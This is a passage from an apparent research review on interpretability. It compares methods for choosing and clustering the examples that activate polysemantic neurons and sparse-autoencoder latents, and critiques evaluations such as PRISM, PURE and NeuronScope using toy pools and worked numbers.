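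Another option is to maximize the sum of distances between all pairs of chosen examples. This also picks one excerpt of each kind from the toy pool, but it can fail in a way that farthest-point selection doesn't. As part of a study of how people choose teaching examples, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (*What Makes a Good Example?*, 2026) compared several criteria on images of invented creatures. Each set of images changes gradually from one creature into another, so every image has a position between 0 and 1.

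Using similarities from ResNet-50, an image classifier, each criterion chose three images per set. On average, the positions were:

| Criterion | Positions of the three images |
|---|---|
| Most typical images | 0.44, 0.5, 0.55 |
| Facility location | 0, 0.5, 0.88 |
| Largest sum of distances | 0, 0.11, 1 |

The last row contains both extremes plus a near-copy of one of them. This makes sense if we measure distance along the line, because with images at 0 and 1 already chosen, a third image at any position $x$ between them adds $x + (1-x) = 1$. A near-copy therefore counts for as much as the midpoint. A DPP would strongly penalize the near-copy because the volume would be close to zero. When the image classifier was a vision transformer instead, the third image was at 0.44, so the problem also depends on the embedding.

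### Covering and spreading are different goals

Facility location, k-medoids, farthest-point selection and an equal-quality DPP all agree when picking three excerpts from the toy pool. Agreement is easy here because the pool has three kinds of excerpt and the display has three places.

A larger example pool of 91 excerpts contains 30 soup recipes, 30 cake recipes, 30 chess excerpts and the timetable. The soups and cakes are two facets of the recipe sense. Soups have similarity 0.8 with one another and 0.7 with cakes, and the other similarities follow the toy pool's rules.

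Every method can begin with a soup excerpt and a chess excerpt, but the third pick depends on the method. Facility location picks a cake excerpt, which adds 0.3 for itself and 0.1 for each of the other 29 cakes, or 3.2 in total, while the timetable adds only 1. Farthest-point selection picks the timetable, which is at distance 1 from everything, while the cake is at distance 0.3 from the soup. An equal-quality DPP also picks the timetable, which scores 1 against 0.51 for the cake.

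| Method | Three picks from the toy pool | Three picks from the larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic's prototypes | Two recipes, one chess | Soup, cake, chess |
| Facility location and k-medoids | Recipe, chess, timetable | Soup, cake, chess |
| Farthest-point selection and equal-quality DPP | Recipe, chess, timetable | Recipe, chess, timetable |

Covering methods score an example by the others it represents, so larger groups count for more. Spreading methods instead score it by how much it differs from the other examples shown, so a single unusual example counts as much as a large group. In the larger pool, facility location would show a third sense instead of the cakes only if that sense had at least four excerpts, whereas a spreading method would show it even if it had only one.

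Spreading can miss secondary senses if the pool contains many stray excerpts. If two more strays join the original toy pool, each unrelated to everything else, there are 82 sets of three mutually unrelated excerpts, and an equal-quality DPP scores them all equally. Of these, 28 leave out recipes or chess, including one made up of only the three strays. Facility location still chooses a recipe, a chess excerpt and one stray.

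*DisC Diversity* (2012) found similar trade-offs on its own datasets. K-medoids selected only central points and left out outliers. Selecting points as far apart as possible missed objects in dense areas, and maximizing the sum of distances selected mostly points on the outskirts.

*DisC Diversity* proposes a method that does some of both. The user sets a radius $r$ instead of the number of examples. Every example in the pool must lie within $r$ of a chosen one, and no two chosen examples may lie within $r$ of each other. With a radius of 0.5, the larger pool gives three excerpts (a recipe, a chess excerpt and the timetable). With a radius of 0.25 it gives four, because soups and cakes now count as different. Setting a radius suits polysemantic features because nobody knows in advance how many senses a feature has. But every stray excerpt takes a place in the display, so a messy pool could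 make the display very long.

### Using activations without losing variety

We can also add activations to a covering method, and there the effect is much milder than in a DPP. The idea is to weight the examples that need covering, not the ones we choose:

$$f(Y) = \sum_{i\in\text{pool}} a_i \max_{j\in Y} S_{ij}$$

In the toy pool, A1 is chosen first, with a score of 38. It already covers most of the recipes' weight, so A2 would add only 1.8, while B1 adds 9.2 and the timetable 2. The display again has one excerpt of each kind, but now it includes the strongest recipe and the strongest chess excerpt. If we square the activations, as we did when the DPP went back to choosing the top three, chess still comes second and another recipe replaces the timetable.

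In a DPP, a strong activation makes an example more desirable even when the display already contains others like it. In weighted facility location, a strong activation makes an example more important to represent, but a similar example can represent it. I think weighted facility location is better suited to explaining a feature, because a reader who has seen one strongly activating recipe learns little from another.

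## Which measure of similarity separates one sense from another?

The toy pools included a similarity score for every pair of excerpts, but similarities between real excerpts depend on the embedding. Even when facility location works as designed, it can miss a sense if the vectors for that sense lie among the vectors for the main sense.

To compare two examples that activate a feature in a language model, researchers can use the whole excerpts, the activating tokens and the words around them, the network's internal vectors at those tokens, or the parts of the network that produced the activations.

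### The whole excerpt

The easiest option is to compare excerpts with a sentence embedder, as PRISM does, so that two excerpts count as similar if they are about similar things. But a feature often responds to one word or phrase, while most of the excerpt is about something else. For example, the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" might have one excerpt from a football report and another from a parenting forum. A sentence embedder would place them far apart, and a method that rewards variety would show them as if they were two senses. BERT's sentence vectors had a similar weakness, since they grouped sentences by corpus.

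In the main test of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a judge sees five excerpts, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A second test, which takes less compute, uses a small sentence embedder to check whether a new activating excerpt is closer to other activating excerpts than to inactive ones. Across 56 latents, the embedder's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, while a language model doing the odd-one-out test reached 0.84. Paulo and Belrose think the main weakness is that the embedding carries little information about the activating token. The embedder has only 22 million parameters, so a larger one might do better, but it would still have no information about which token matters.

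Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, represent a text by the SAE latents it activates. This gives more control over the comparison, because they can keep only the latents related to a chosen property, such as tone. The method works well when the researcher knows which property to look for, but for an unexplained feature, that property is what we are trying to discover.

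*NeuronScope* (2026) splits a written explanation of a neuron into segments, then embeds and clusters those segments instead of the excerpts. For one neuron in a Llama model, the clusters correspond to three activation patterns. Using the explanation removes irrelevant topics, but clustering can't recover a sense that the explanation left out.

### The activating token and the words around it

Cropping removes much of the irrelevant material. In a model that processes text from left to right, words after the activating token can't affect the activation, so the crop can end at that token. Two crops then count as similar if they contain similar words.

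A short crop works badly for features with varied wording. The latent for idioms activates on "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", which share no important word, so comparing short crops could split one sense into many facets. A short crop also misses triggers that appear before it in the text.

The same problem occurs with images. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) cropped images to the part that mattered to a neuron and embedded the crops with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Neuron 271 of an image classifier seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the blades of toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the neuron seems to respond to the same shape in both.

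### The network's internal vector

A network's hidden state, its own vector at the activating token, includes information from the context and is much closer to what the feature responds to than an outside embedder's vector is. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters a neuron's top images using internal activations of this kind.

However, the hidden state contains everything the layer represents about the input, and the feature may use only a little of it. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of neuron 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contain airplanes and others contain boats, which make the hidden states differ even though they have nothing to do with the neuron. For several other neurons, many of the top images showed a single class, such as custard apples. These images were so similar that they formed one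 cluster, and everything else went into the other cluster.

In language models, a word's form can have a similar effect. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, wanted to know whether neurons that activate for both a lender and a riverside combine two concepts or just respond to the word "bank". They took 407 words with at least two distant meanings from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared neuron activations for four kinds of sentence pair, which we can illustrate with "bank":

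| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

In all nine language models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. For the largest model the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the full range between the top-left and bottom-right cells:

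$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{both the same} - \text{neither the same}}$$

A positive value means that word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. A kernel built on these activations would therefore give the two senses of "bank" a higher similarity than "bank" and "lender", particularly in early layers. So it could merge the two senses of a feature that responds to loans and rivers for separate reasons.

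Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, also found that SAE latents from deeper layers separate word meanings better. They gave GPT-2 pairs of sentences in which a word such as "space" had the same meaning or different meanings, and checked whether the same latent was the most active one in both sentences. A researcher could therefore compare examples using the hidden state from a later layer than the feature's own, though it would then include processing that happened after the feature activated.

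### Do SAE latents track word forms?

For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa also counted the SAE latents that activated on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one meaning. They called a latent *sense-blind* if it activated for both meanings and its average activations differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer and the model, 18% to 36% of the counted latents were sense-blind. The share was no lower in an SAE for GPT-2 with 128,000 latents than in one with 32,000.

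Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these latents track a word form and not a concept. The percentages apply only to latents that are active for words with several meanings, so they don't imply that a third of all latents behave this way. The main example, latent 5132, also doesn't fit the conclusion. It is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and activates on 47.5% of all inputs. A latent that responds to so many different words can't be tracking the form of any one of them, and looks more like the dense latents that track position or grammar. Sense-blindness therefore includes latents that respond to anything both sentences share. The measured difference is also noisy. With about ten sentences per meaning, its standard error is roughly 0.45 standard deviations, close to the cutoff of 0.5. The range of 18% to 36% is best read as a rough estimate of how often latents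 ignore meaning.

If a latent responds to one word form, a similarity measure should merge that word's meanings. "The word 'bank'" fully describes such a latent, and a sentence embedder that separated lenders from riversides would make it look polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa sensibly recommend checking whether the top examples share a word before drawing conclusions about senses.

They also found that word form occupies a small part of the activation space. They subtracted the average activations for a word's synonyms from those for the word, then found the main directions in which these differences vary. Removing 20 of these directions closed 37% to 51% of the gap between shared words and shared meanings, and removing 50 reversed it. A kernel that leaves out these directions would depend less on word form, but finding them requires lists of synonyms.

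### What caused the activation

A unit's activation comes from a weighted sum, so we can write down what each input contributed. If $h$ is the vector of inputs and $w$ the unit's weights, the contributions are

$$c = (w_1h_1,\; w_2h_2,\; \dots,\; w_nh_n).$$

The entries of $c$ add up to the unit's activation before the bias and the activation function. Two examples count as similar if the same inputs contributed to the activation in similar proportions, whatever else the examples contain. In the "vegetation on the horizon" case, inputs that represent boats should have little weight, so they barely affect $c$.

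PURE uses this idea. For each of a neuron's 100 top images, Dreyer and colleagues multiplied each activation in the layer below by the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to it. For an active unit that computes a plain weighted sum, these products equal $c$. They then clustered the images by these products into two groups with k-means. One neuron's images separated into printed letters and orcas, and another's into lipstick and boars.

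Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the last layer before the output in three ResNet image classifiers. Its groups were more distinct than those made from hidden states, and almost as distinct as those made by cropping every image and embedding it with DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The researchers measured distinctness by the distance between CLIP embeddings, so PURE would score lower whenever it correctly grouped windmills with dogs' ears. They acknowledge that human judgments would be valuable.

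Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applied the same multiplication to every neuron in GPT-2 Small. Compared with plain hidden states, it reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. The clusters are therefore tidier, but they may not match the senses. Individual cases are encouraging, though. For one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1, but the rare ones still formed a separate cluster.

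Two later methods split the unit itself. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a polysemantic channel with several channels that each activate for one concept, but it needs labelled data. *DUNE* clusters contribution vectors without labels, then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits whose activations always add up to the original unit's. On the image model DINOv2, DUNE's subunits scored 65 on a measure of how coherent their top examples are, compared with 36 for the original units.

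Comparing contributions can still group images by class, as PURE did for two neurons whose top images included many lacewings or buckeyes. The contributions also come from only one layer back. If a unit simply copies a neuron in the layer below that responds to both cats and cars, every example has a single contribution, from that neuron, so cats and cars have a similarity of 1. Dreyer and colleagues suggest tracing the causes further back, which might separate them.

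The result can also depend on the coordinates. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1) and inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) has contribution vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with similarity 0. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0), and the inputs become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations haven't changed, but both contribution vectors are now (1, 0), with similarity 1. This isn't a problem when each coordinate is a separate neuron, as in PURE and DUNE. It can be a problem for Foote's inputs and those of many SAEs, because they are vectors that a language model passes from layer to layer, and their individual coordinates have no obvious meaning.

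### Resolution

Even with a good embedding, someone has to decide how similar two excerpts must be to count as the same kind. The Gaussian kernel includes this decision in its width, or bandwidth, which narrows as $\gamma$ increases. To see the effect, suppose we apply the kernel to the vectors of the 91 excerpts from the previous section, which include the soups, cakes, chess excerpts and timetable, and group excerpts whose similarity is above 0.5.

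| $\gamma$ | Two soups | Soup and cake | Soup and chess | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 3 (recipes, chess, timetable) |
| 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 4 (soups, cakes, chess, timetable) |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 91 |

None of these values is correct in itself. A wide kernel merges senses, and narrowing it splits them into facets and eventually into single excerpts.

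The number of clusters is a similar choice. PURE's two clusters were too few for neuron 1177, which seems to have three senses. Foote instead sets a distance threshold of 0.5, but also shows the tree of smaller clusters merging into larger ones, so a reader can see both facets and senses. DUNE uses HDBSCAN, which finds the number of clusters from the density of the points. It leaves sparse points unclustered, and these would probably include outlier activations.

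Some embeddings also give unrelated inputs a fairly high similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.52 for a CLIP model, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. Some selections change if we raise the similarity between unrelated excerpts in the original toy pool from 0 to 0.6 and leave the similarity within a sense at 0.8.

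| Method | Unrelated excerpts at 0 | Unrelated excerpts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic's prototypes | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1, A2 |
| ProtoDash | A1, B1, then A2 or C | A1, B1, C |
| DPP, equal quality | A1, B1, C | A1, B1, C |
| DPP, square root of the activation | A1, A2, B1 | A1, A2, B1 |
| Facility location, weighted by activation | A1, B1, C | A1, B1, A2 |
| DisC with radius 0.5 | One of each kind | A single excerpt |

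DisC changes the most because every excerpt now lies within 0.5 of every other, so one recipe covers the whole pool. Any fixed threshold has this problem when the embedding changes. The DPP that uses activations still narrowly includes chess. Its best set has a determinant of 77.8, against 74.9 for the top three, but the top three have the larger determinant once the similarity passes about 0.62. ProtoDash still finds chess, but the chess excerpt's weight after two picks rises from 0.26 to 0.37, although chess is no more common than before.

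Removing the part that all the vectors share partly solves this problem. In this version of the toy pool, removing it and rescaling the vectors to length 1 gives a similarity of 0.5 within a sense and 0 between senses. Researchers could estimate the shared part by averaging the embeddings of a broad sample of text. Averaging the feature's own pool would be riskier, because that average also contains much of the main sense.

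### Scoring a feature's spread

With a similarity measure, we can also score how varied a feature's examples are without selecting any. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes the MonoSemanticity score, an average similarity over all pairs of images in which strongly activating pairs count more. With activations $a_n$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $s_{nm}$ the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, the weighted average is

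$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\ne m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m} a_n a_m}.$$

The original mixed toy pool scores 0.48, and a pool of recipes alone would score 0.8. When we raise the similarity between unrelated excerpts to 0.6, the mixed pool scores 0.72.

Real scores shift in the same way. Neurons in a CLIP model averaged 0.01 when similarity was measured with DINOv2 and 0.48 when it was measured with another CLIP model. The latents of one SAE averaged 0.20 and 0.62. The SAE scores higher with either embedder, but we can't interpret a score of 0.5 without knowing how similar two random images are with the same embedder.

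The score agrees with people fairly well. Participants saw the 16 top-activating images for each of two units and chose the more focused set. The majority choice among three participants matched the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores were nearly equal and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. Because participants saw only top-activating images, the study doesn't test whether the score detects senses that activate a unit more weakly.

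Filus and Pokuciński avoid an outside embedder by describing each image as the set of SAE latents it activates. The similarity of two images is the number of latents they share divided by the number that either activates, and a latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. Their score agreed closely with the MonoSemanticity score when the latter used DINOv3 similarities, and less consistently when it used CLIP. In one SAE, their score was 0.12 for a latent that responded to islands and musical instruments, and 0.05 for one that responded to animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score ranked the two in the opposite order. But overlap in latents also depends on the whole image, so a vegetation detector whose images contained different vehicles might again look less focused than it is.

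Any average over pairs can miss a rare sense. In a pool of 95 recipes and five chess excerpts with equal activations, both excerpts share a sense in 90% of pairs, so the score is 0.72. A feature that responded only to recipes would get the same score if the recipes were slightly more varied.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a measure that is less sensitive to how many examples each sense has. The measure divides a neuron's examples into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and gives a higher polysemanticity score the more the two sums differ. If one cluster contains the 95 recipes and the other the five chess excerpts, the sums are completely dissimilar, however rare chess is.

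That depends on finding those clusters. Suppose the recipes are 48 soups and 47 cakes, with similarity 0.7 between a soup and a cake. The best two k-means clusters are then recipes and chess, and the difference between their sums (1 minus the cosine similarity) is 1. If the similarity between soups and cakes is 0.6, the best division separates soups from cakes and groups the chess excerpts with one of them. The difference falls to 0.26, and the clusters split the common sense into two facets instead of isolating the rare sense.

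## What happened when researchers grouped the activating examples of real neurons and features?

Researchers have been grouping the inputs that activate real neurons and features by similarity since at least 2016, almost always with clustering algorithms. Nobody seems to have applied ProtoDash or determinantal point processes to this problem yet, though MMD-critic has been used once on a similar problem.

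### The nearest thing to a direct application

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, used MMD-critic to illustrate concepts inside image classifiers such as ResNet50. Their method handles one class of images at a time, say Chihuahuas:

1. Run the classifier on training images of the class and record the activations of a late layer at each position in each image.
2. Train a small autoencoder to compress these activations into a short list of non-negative numbers (32 in their examples). Each number stands for one concept, much as an SAE latent does.
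3. Use MMD-critic to choose prototypes for each concept from the training images.

The reader sees five prototypes per concept, with a heat map over the parts of each image that express it.

This is prototype selection for a learned unit, but it can't show whether the method reveals secondary senses because all the images belong to one class. The prototypes can show different facets of Chihuahuas but never an unrelated input such as a car. Akpudo and colleagues also describe MMD-critic as retrieving images with high activations, but activation plays no part in its objective, so any preference for strongly activating images has to come from the pool of candidate images. Their main tests compare TraNCE with 17 other explanation methods by measuring how well the classifier's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Those scores don't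 depend on which images MMD-critic picks.

Most pipelines for describing features still choose examples by activation strength, and Van der Ben and colleagues call the ten highest-activating sequences the "standard" choice. A pipeline without a grouping step may also have no suitable category for a polysemantic latent. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which experts sort SAE latents, and the descriptions that language models wrote for them, into five categories. None of the five is for a latent with several clear senses. The closest is "noisy activation", for latents whose examples are varied and share no coherent pattern, and one suggested response is to filter such latents out. A latent that activates on both recipes and chess could easily be put in this category.

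Some methods use similarity to make the displayed examples more uniform. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) searches a neuron's top images for a group with high average similarity, as measured by CLIP, then asks a language model what the group has in common. In the toy pool, a search for the four excerpts most similar to one another would return four recipes. The description would probably be accurate, but it would leave out the chess excerpts.

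### One picture per cluster

Nguyen and colleagues wanted synthetic images that show what a neuron responds to. The usual technique starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the neuron is very active. For a neuron with several facets, this tends to mix them, giving a bell pepper that is partly green and partly red. Multifaceted Feature Visualization makes a separate picture for each facet:

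1. Collect a pool of images for the neuron.
2. Represent each image by its activations in a late layer (4,096 numbers), and reduce these to two numbers with standard techniques that keep similar images close together.
3. Form ten clusters with k-means.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster into one blurry image.
5. Start from this average and adjust the pixels to increase the neuron's activation, with penalties that keep the picture looking natural.

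The ten pictures for the output neuron that detects bell peppers include a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow ones, and green ones on a cutting board. Pictures for the grocery store neuron include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park.

The pool for an output neuron was about 1,300 training images with its class label. As in TraNCE, this rules out senses outside the class. Hidden neurons have no label, so for each one the researchers took the 1,000 validation images (2% of 50,000) that activated it most. They also tried much smaller pools, from 0.05% to 0.3%, but the pictures didn't improve.

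One hidden neuron seemed to produce a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it might respond to "something underwater". They say the clusters might be impure, in which case using more clusters would separate turtles from divers, or the neuron might represent something abstract that covers them all. They tried two techniques for tracing which parts of an image caused the activation, but these didn't settle the question.

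The final step, synthesis, could also lose a facet that the clustering had found. When the optimization started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced a whole one. For another neuron, it produced a yellow dog from both a white photocopier and a truck. For a neuron that detects fishing reels, Nguyen and colleagues also printed the four real images nearest to the centre of each cluster. These are effectively prototypes, and they are probably more reliable than the synthesized images for finding out which kinds of input activate a neuron, because synthesis can't change what they show.

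The method found hardly any facets in the first two layers and increasingly varied ones from the third layer up. In *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sadeghi (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about another image classifier, VGG16. For each neuron, Sadeghi took the 100 image patches that activated it most and counted how many came from each of 1,000 object classes. Sadeghi counted a neuron as multifaceted if its patches were spread across many classes, and such neurons were more common in the lower layers.

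The networks were different, but most of the disagreement probably comes from the different definitions of a facet. An early-layer neuron that detects diagonal edges will respond to dogs, bridges and teapots. It has many facets if they are counted by class, but only one if its patches are grouped by the layer's own activations, because all the patches are diagonal edges. The same problem arises for a single image, such as the spoon that activates a dog-fur neuron.

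Sadeghi also used independent component analysis to extract eight patterns from each neuron's 100 patches. This method treats a set of images as mixtures of a few underlying patterns. Sadeghi had to set the number of patterns in advance, as with the ten clusters. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number of facets automatically as an important open question.

### Five descriptions for each feature

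*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* applies the same idea to language models, with text descriptions in place of pictures. It has three steps:

1. *Sampling.* Run the model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and rank the excerpts by the feature's average activation. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%.
2. *Clustering.* Convert each excerpt into a vector with a sentence embedder, and form five clusters with k-means.
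3. *Labelling.* For each cluster, show Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description of what they share.

The procedure therefore still uses top-k selection within each cluster. With three clusters instead of five, it would divide the toy pool into recipes, chess and the timetable, and the strongest excerpt from each would be A1, B1 and C. Facility location weighted by activation chooses the same three excerpts.

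To score a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then measured the feature's activation on them and on 1,000 control texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the feature more than a control text does. A useless description should get about 0.5. They tested about 60 randomly chosen features from each of four models. The baselines were OpenAI's 2023 descriptions for GPT-2 XL neurons and, for the other models, descriptions from Output-Centric, a 2025 method that considers a feature's effect on the model's output. Both baselines give one description per feature.

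| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Other method, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Gemma Scope is Google's set of SAEs for its Gemma models. PRISM's best description scores higher on GPT-2 XL, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.78 to 0.91 against 0.56 to 0.73). On Llama the lead is smaller and the intervals overlap. On SAE latents, PRISM ties in one comparison and narrowly loses another.

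### Why the best of five is an uneven match

The first column of the table compares the highest of five scores with a single score. Scores vary by chance, since some sets of ten texts happen to activate a neuron more than others, so the highest of five will usually be above average. If useless descriptions scored 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.11, the best of five would average about 0.63.

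The researchers ran two checks on GPT-2 XL that show how large this effect is. In one, they gave each neuron five descriptions that PRISM had written for other neurons. In the other, they replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random sentences, grouped them at random and had Gemini label the clusters.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
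| From clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's real descriptions score much higher than either control, which supports the method. But the best of five descriptions of the wrong neuron scores 0.65, about the same as a single OpenAI description of the right neuron. The baseline for PRISM's best description is therefore roughly 0.65, which it beats by 0.20. On average, PRISM's descriptions beat those of the wrong neuron by 0.13, and OpenAI's single description beats the same control by 0.12. A typical PRISM description of a GPT-2 XL neuron is therefore about as good as an OpenAI one.

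The average isn't entirely fair either. If a neuron has one sense that activates it strongly and another that activates it moderately, a correct description of the second sense will lower the average, even though it tells the reader something new. A fairer comparison would let the single-description method also write five descriptions from its usual display and keep the best one.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that neither column measures whether the five descriptions cover the neuron's senses. The score measures whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron, not whether each of the neuron's activating examples fits some description. A neuron for recipes, chess and timetables could get a nearly perfect best-of-five score from one good description of recipes and four useless ones. PRISM may well find secondary senses, but it would get no credit for them on this test.

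### Neurons against latents

Surprisingly, PRISM does much worse on SAE latents, which researchers designed to be easier to interpret. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* presents the result as support for recent doubts about SAEs. But some of the gap may come from how PRISM ranks and scores text. Both steps average the activation over a whole text of up to 512 tokens. A latent that responds to a single word has a small average unless the word keeps recurring, so its pool will favour repetitive excerpts.

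The printed formula for AUC also counts only cases where the matching text has the higher activation, so a tie counts as a loss. Ties should be common, because an SAE latent is exactly zero on many texts. If the code follows the formula, this could explain why the average description of a Gemma Scope latent scores 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The comparison between PRISM and Output-Centric on the same latents is less affected, because the same formula applies to both.

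PRISM also scores how polysemantic a feature is by embedding its five descriptions and averaging their similarities. A lower score means more varied descriptions, and so a more polysemantic feature. By this measure, the Gemma Scope latents were the least polysemantic and the Llama neurons the most. In some layers, a Llama neuron's five descriptions were hardly more alike than five descriptions taken from random neurons.

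The Llama result is hard to interpret. The neurons may have many senses, but descriptions can also differ because they are wrong in different ways. PRISM's descriptions of Llama neurons scored 0.52 on average, so most of them predict very little. The sentence embedder may also contribute, since it groups excerpts by topic. Ait Hou and Hwa found a related problem with standard measures of polysemanticity. In their dataset of words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons simply shared a word form.

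The human check covered only six features. One co-author labelled each feature's clusters without seeing Gemini's descriptions and rated how polysemantic each feature seemed. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the co-author and Gemini both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author also wrote "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". For a second neuron, nearly all the labels from both were about units of time. The co-author's ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores, but with six features a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The co-author also labelled clusters that PRISM had already formed, so the check couldn't reveal senses that the clustering had missed.

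### What five clusters and the top 1% leave out

K-means always returns as many clusters as requested, whatever the data look like. In the toy pool, the first three clusters are recipes, chess and the timetable. With five clusters requested, k-means has to split the recipes or the chess excerpts further, and every such split is equally good here. The language model would then write separate descriptions for arbitrary groups of recipes. PRISM's similarity score is meant to detect this, because the descriptions should be nearly the same.

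A fixed number of clusters can also be too small. Suppose PRISM's 1,000 excerpts consist mostly of five equally common kinds of recipe, with similarity 0.8 within a kind and 0.7 between kinds, plus a few chess excerpts that have similarity 0.8 to one another and 0 to the recipes. With five clusters, k-means can either give each kind of recipe its own cluster and put the chess excerpts in with one of them, or merge two kinds of recipe and give chess its own cluster. K-means minimises the squared distances from excerpts to their cluster centres, so chess gets its own cluster only if there are at least 14 chess excerpts.

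If there were ten chess excerpts, one cluster would contain all of them and 198 recipes. The language model receives only the 20 strongest excerpts in that cluster. If chess and recipes activate the feature equally, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is about chess, and otherwise usually only one or two are. The model's description will almost certainly be about recipes.

The pool is even more restrictive. Suppose chess and recipes are equally common among the feature's activating examples, with bell-shaped activations of the same width, but chess activates the feature a little less on average. If the gap is one standard deviation, chess makes up only about 5% of the top 1%, or 53 of 1,000 excerpts, which is enough for a cluster in the example above. If the gap is two standard deviations, the expected number of chess excerpts is about one, so clustering would start with almost no examples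 of half of what activates the feature.

The researchers tried other parts of the activation range on GPT-2 XL. Drawing excerpts from the top quarter instead of the top 1% gave the same scores, 0.85 for the best description and 0.65 for the average. This suggests that PRISM could use a much wider pool of excerpts, which would help it capture senses that activate a feature less strongly. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.53, about the same as for clusters of random sentences.

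That drop isn't good evidence that weak activations are meaningless, because a description scores well only if matching texts activate the neuron *more* than control texts do. An accurate description of texts that activate a neuron less than usual should score below 0.5, so the test can't distinguish a good description of weak inputs from a bad one.

PRISM is also slow. It takes about nine minutes per feature on a high-end GPU, so describing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take one GPU more than five years.

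### Clustering hypotheses instead of excerpts

*NeuronScope* (2026) also starts from strongly activating excerpts, but it groups written explanations instead of the excerpts themselves:

1. GPT-4o reads the top excerpts and writes broad hypotheses about the neuron, keeping every plausible pattern.
2. GPT-4o splits the hypotheses into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
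3. An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that DUNE also uses, groups them. Two conditions are enough to form a group.
4. The condition nearest to the centre of each group represents it.
5. GPT-4o rewrites each representative up to five times, with eight candidates per round, keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

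This method avoids fixing the number of groups in advance. The researchers applied it to 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. Each score below is the correlation between the real activations and those that a simulator model predicts from the description, averaged over the layers.

| Model | Groups per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
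| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

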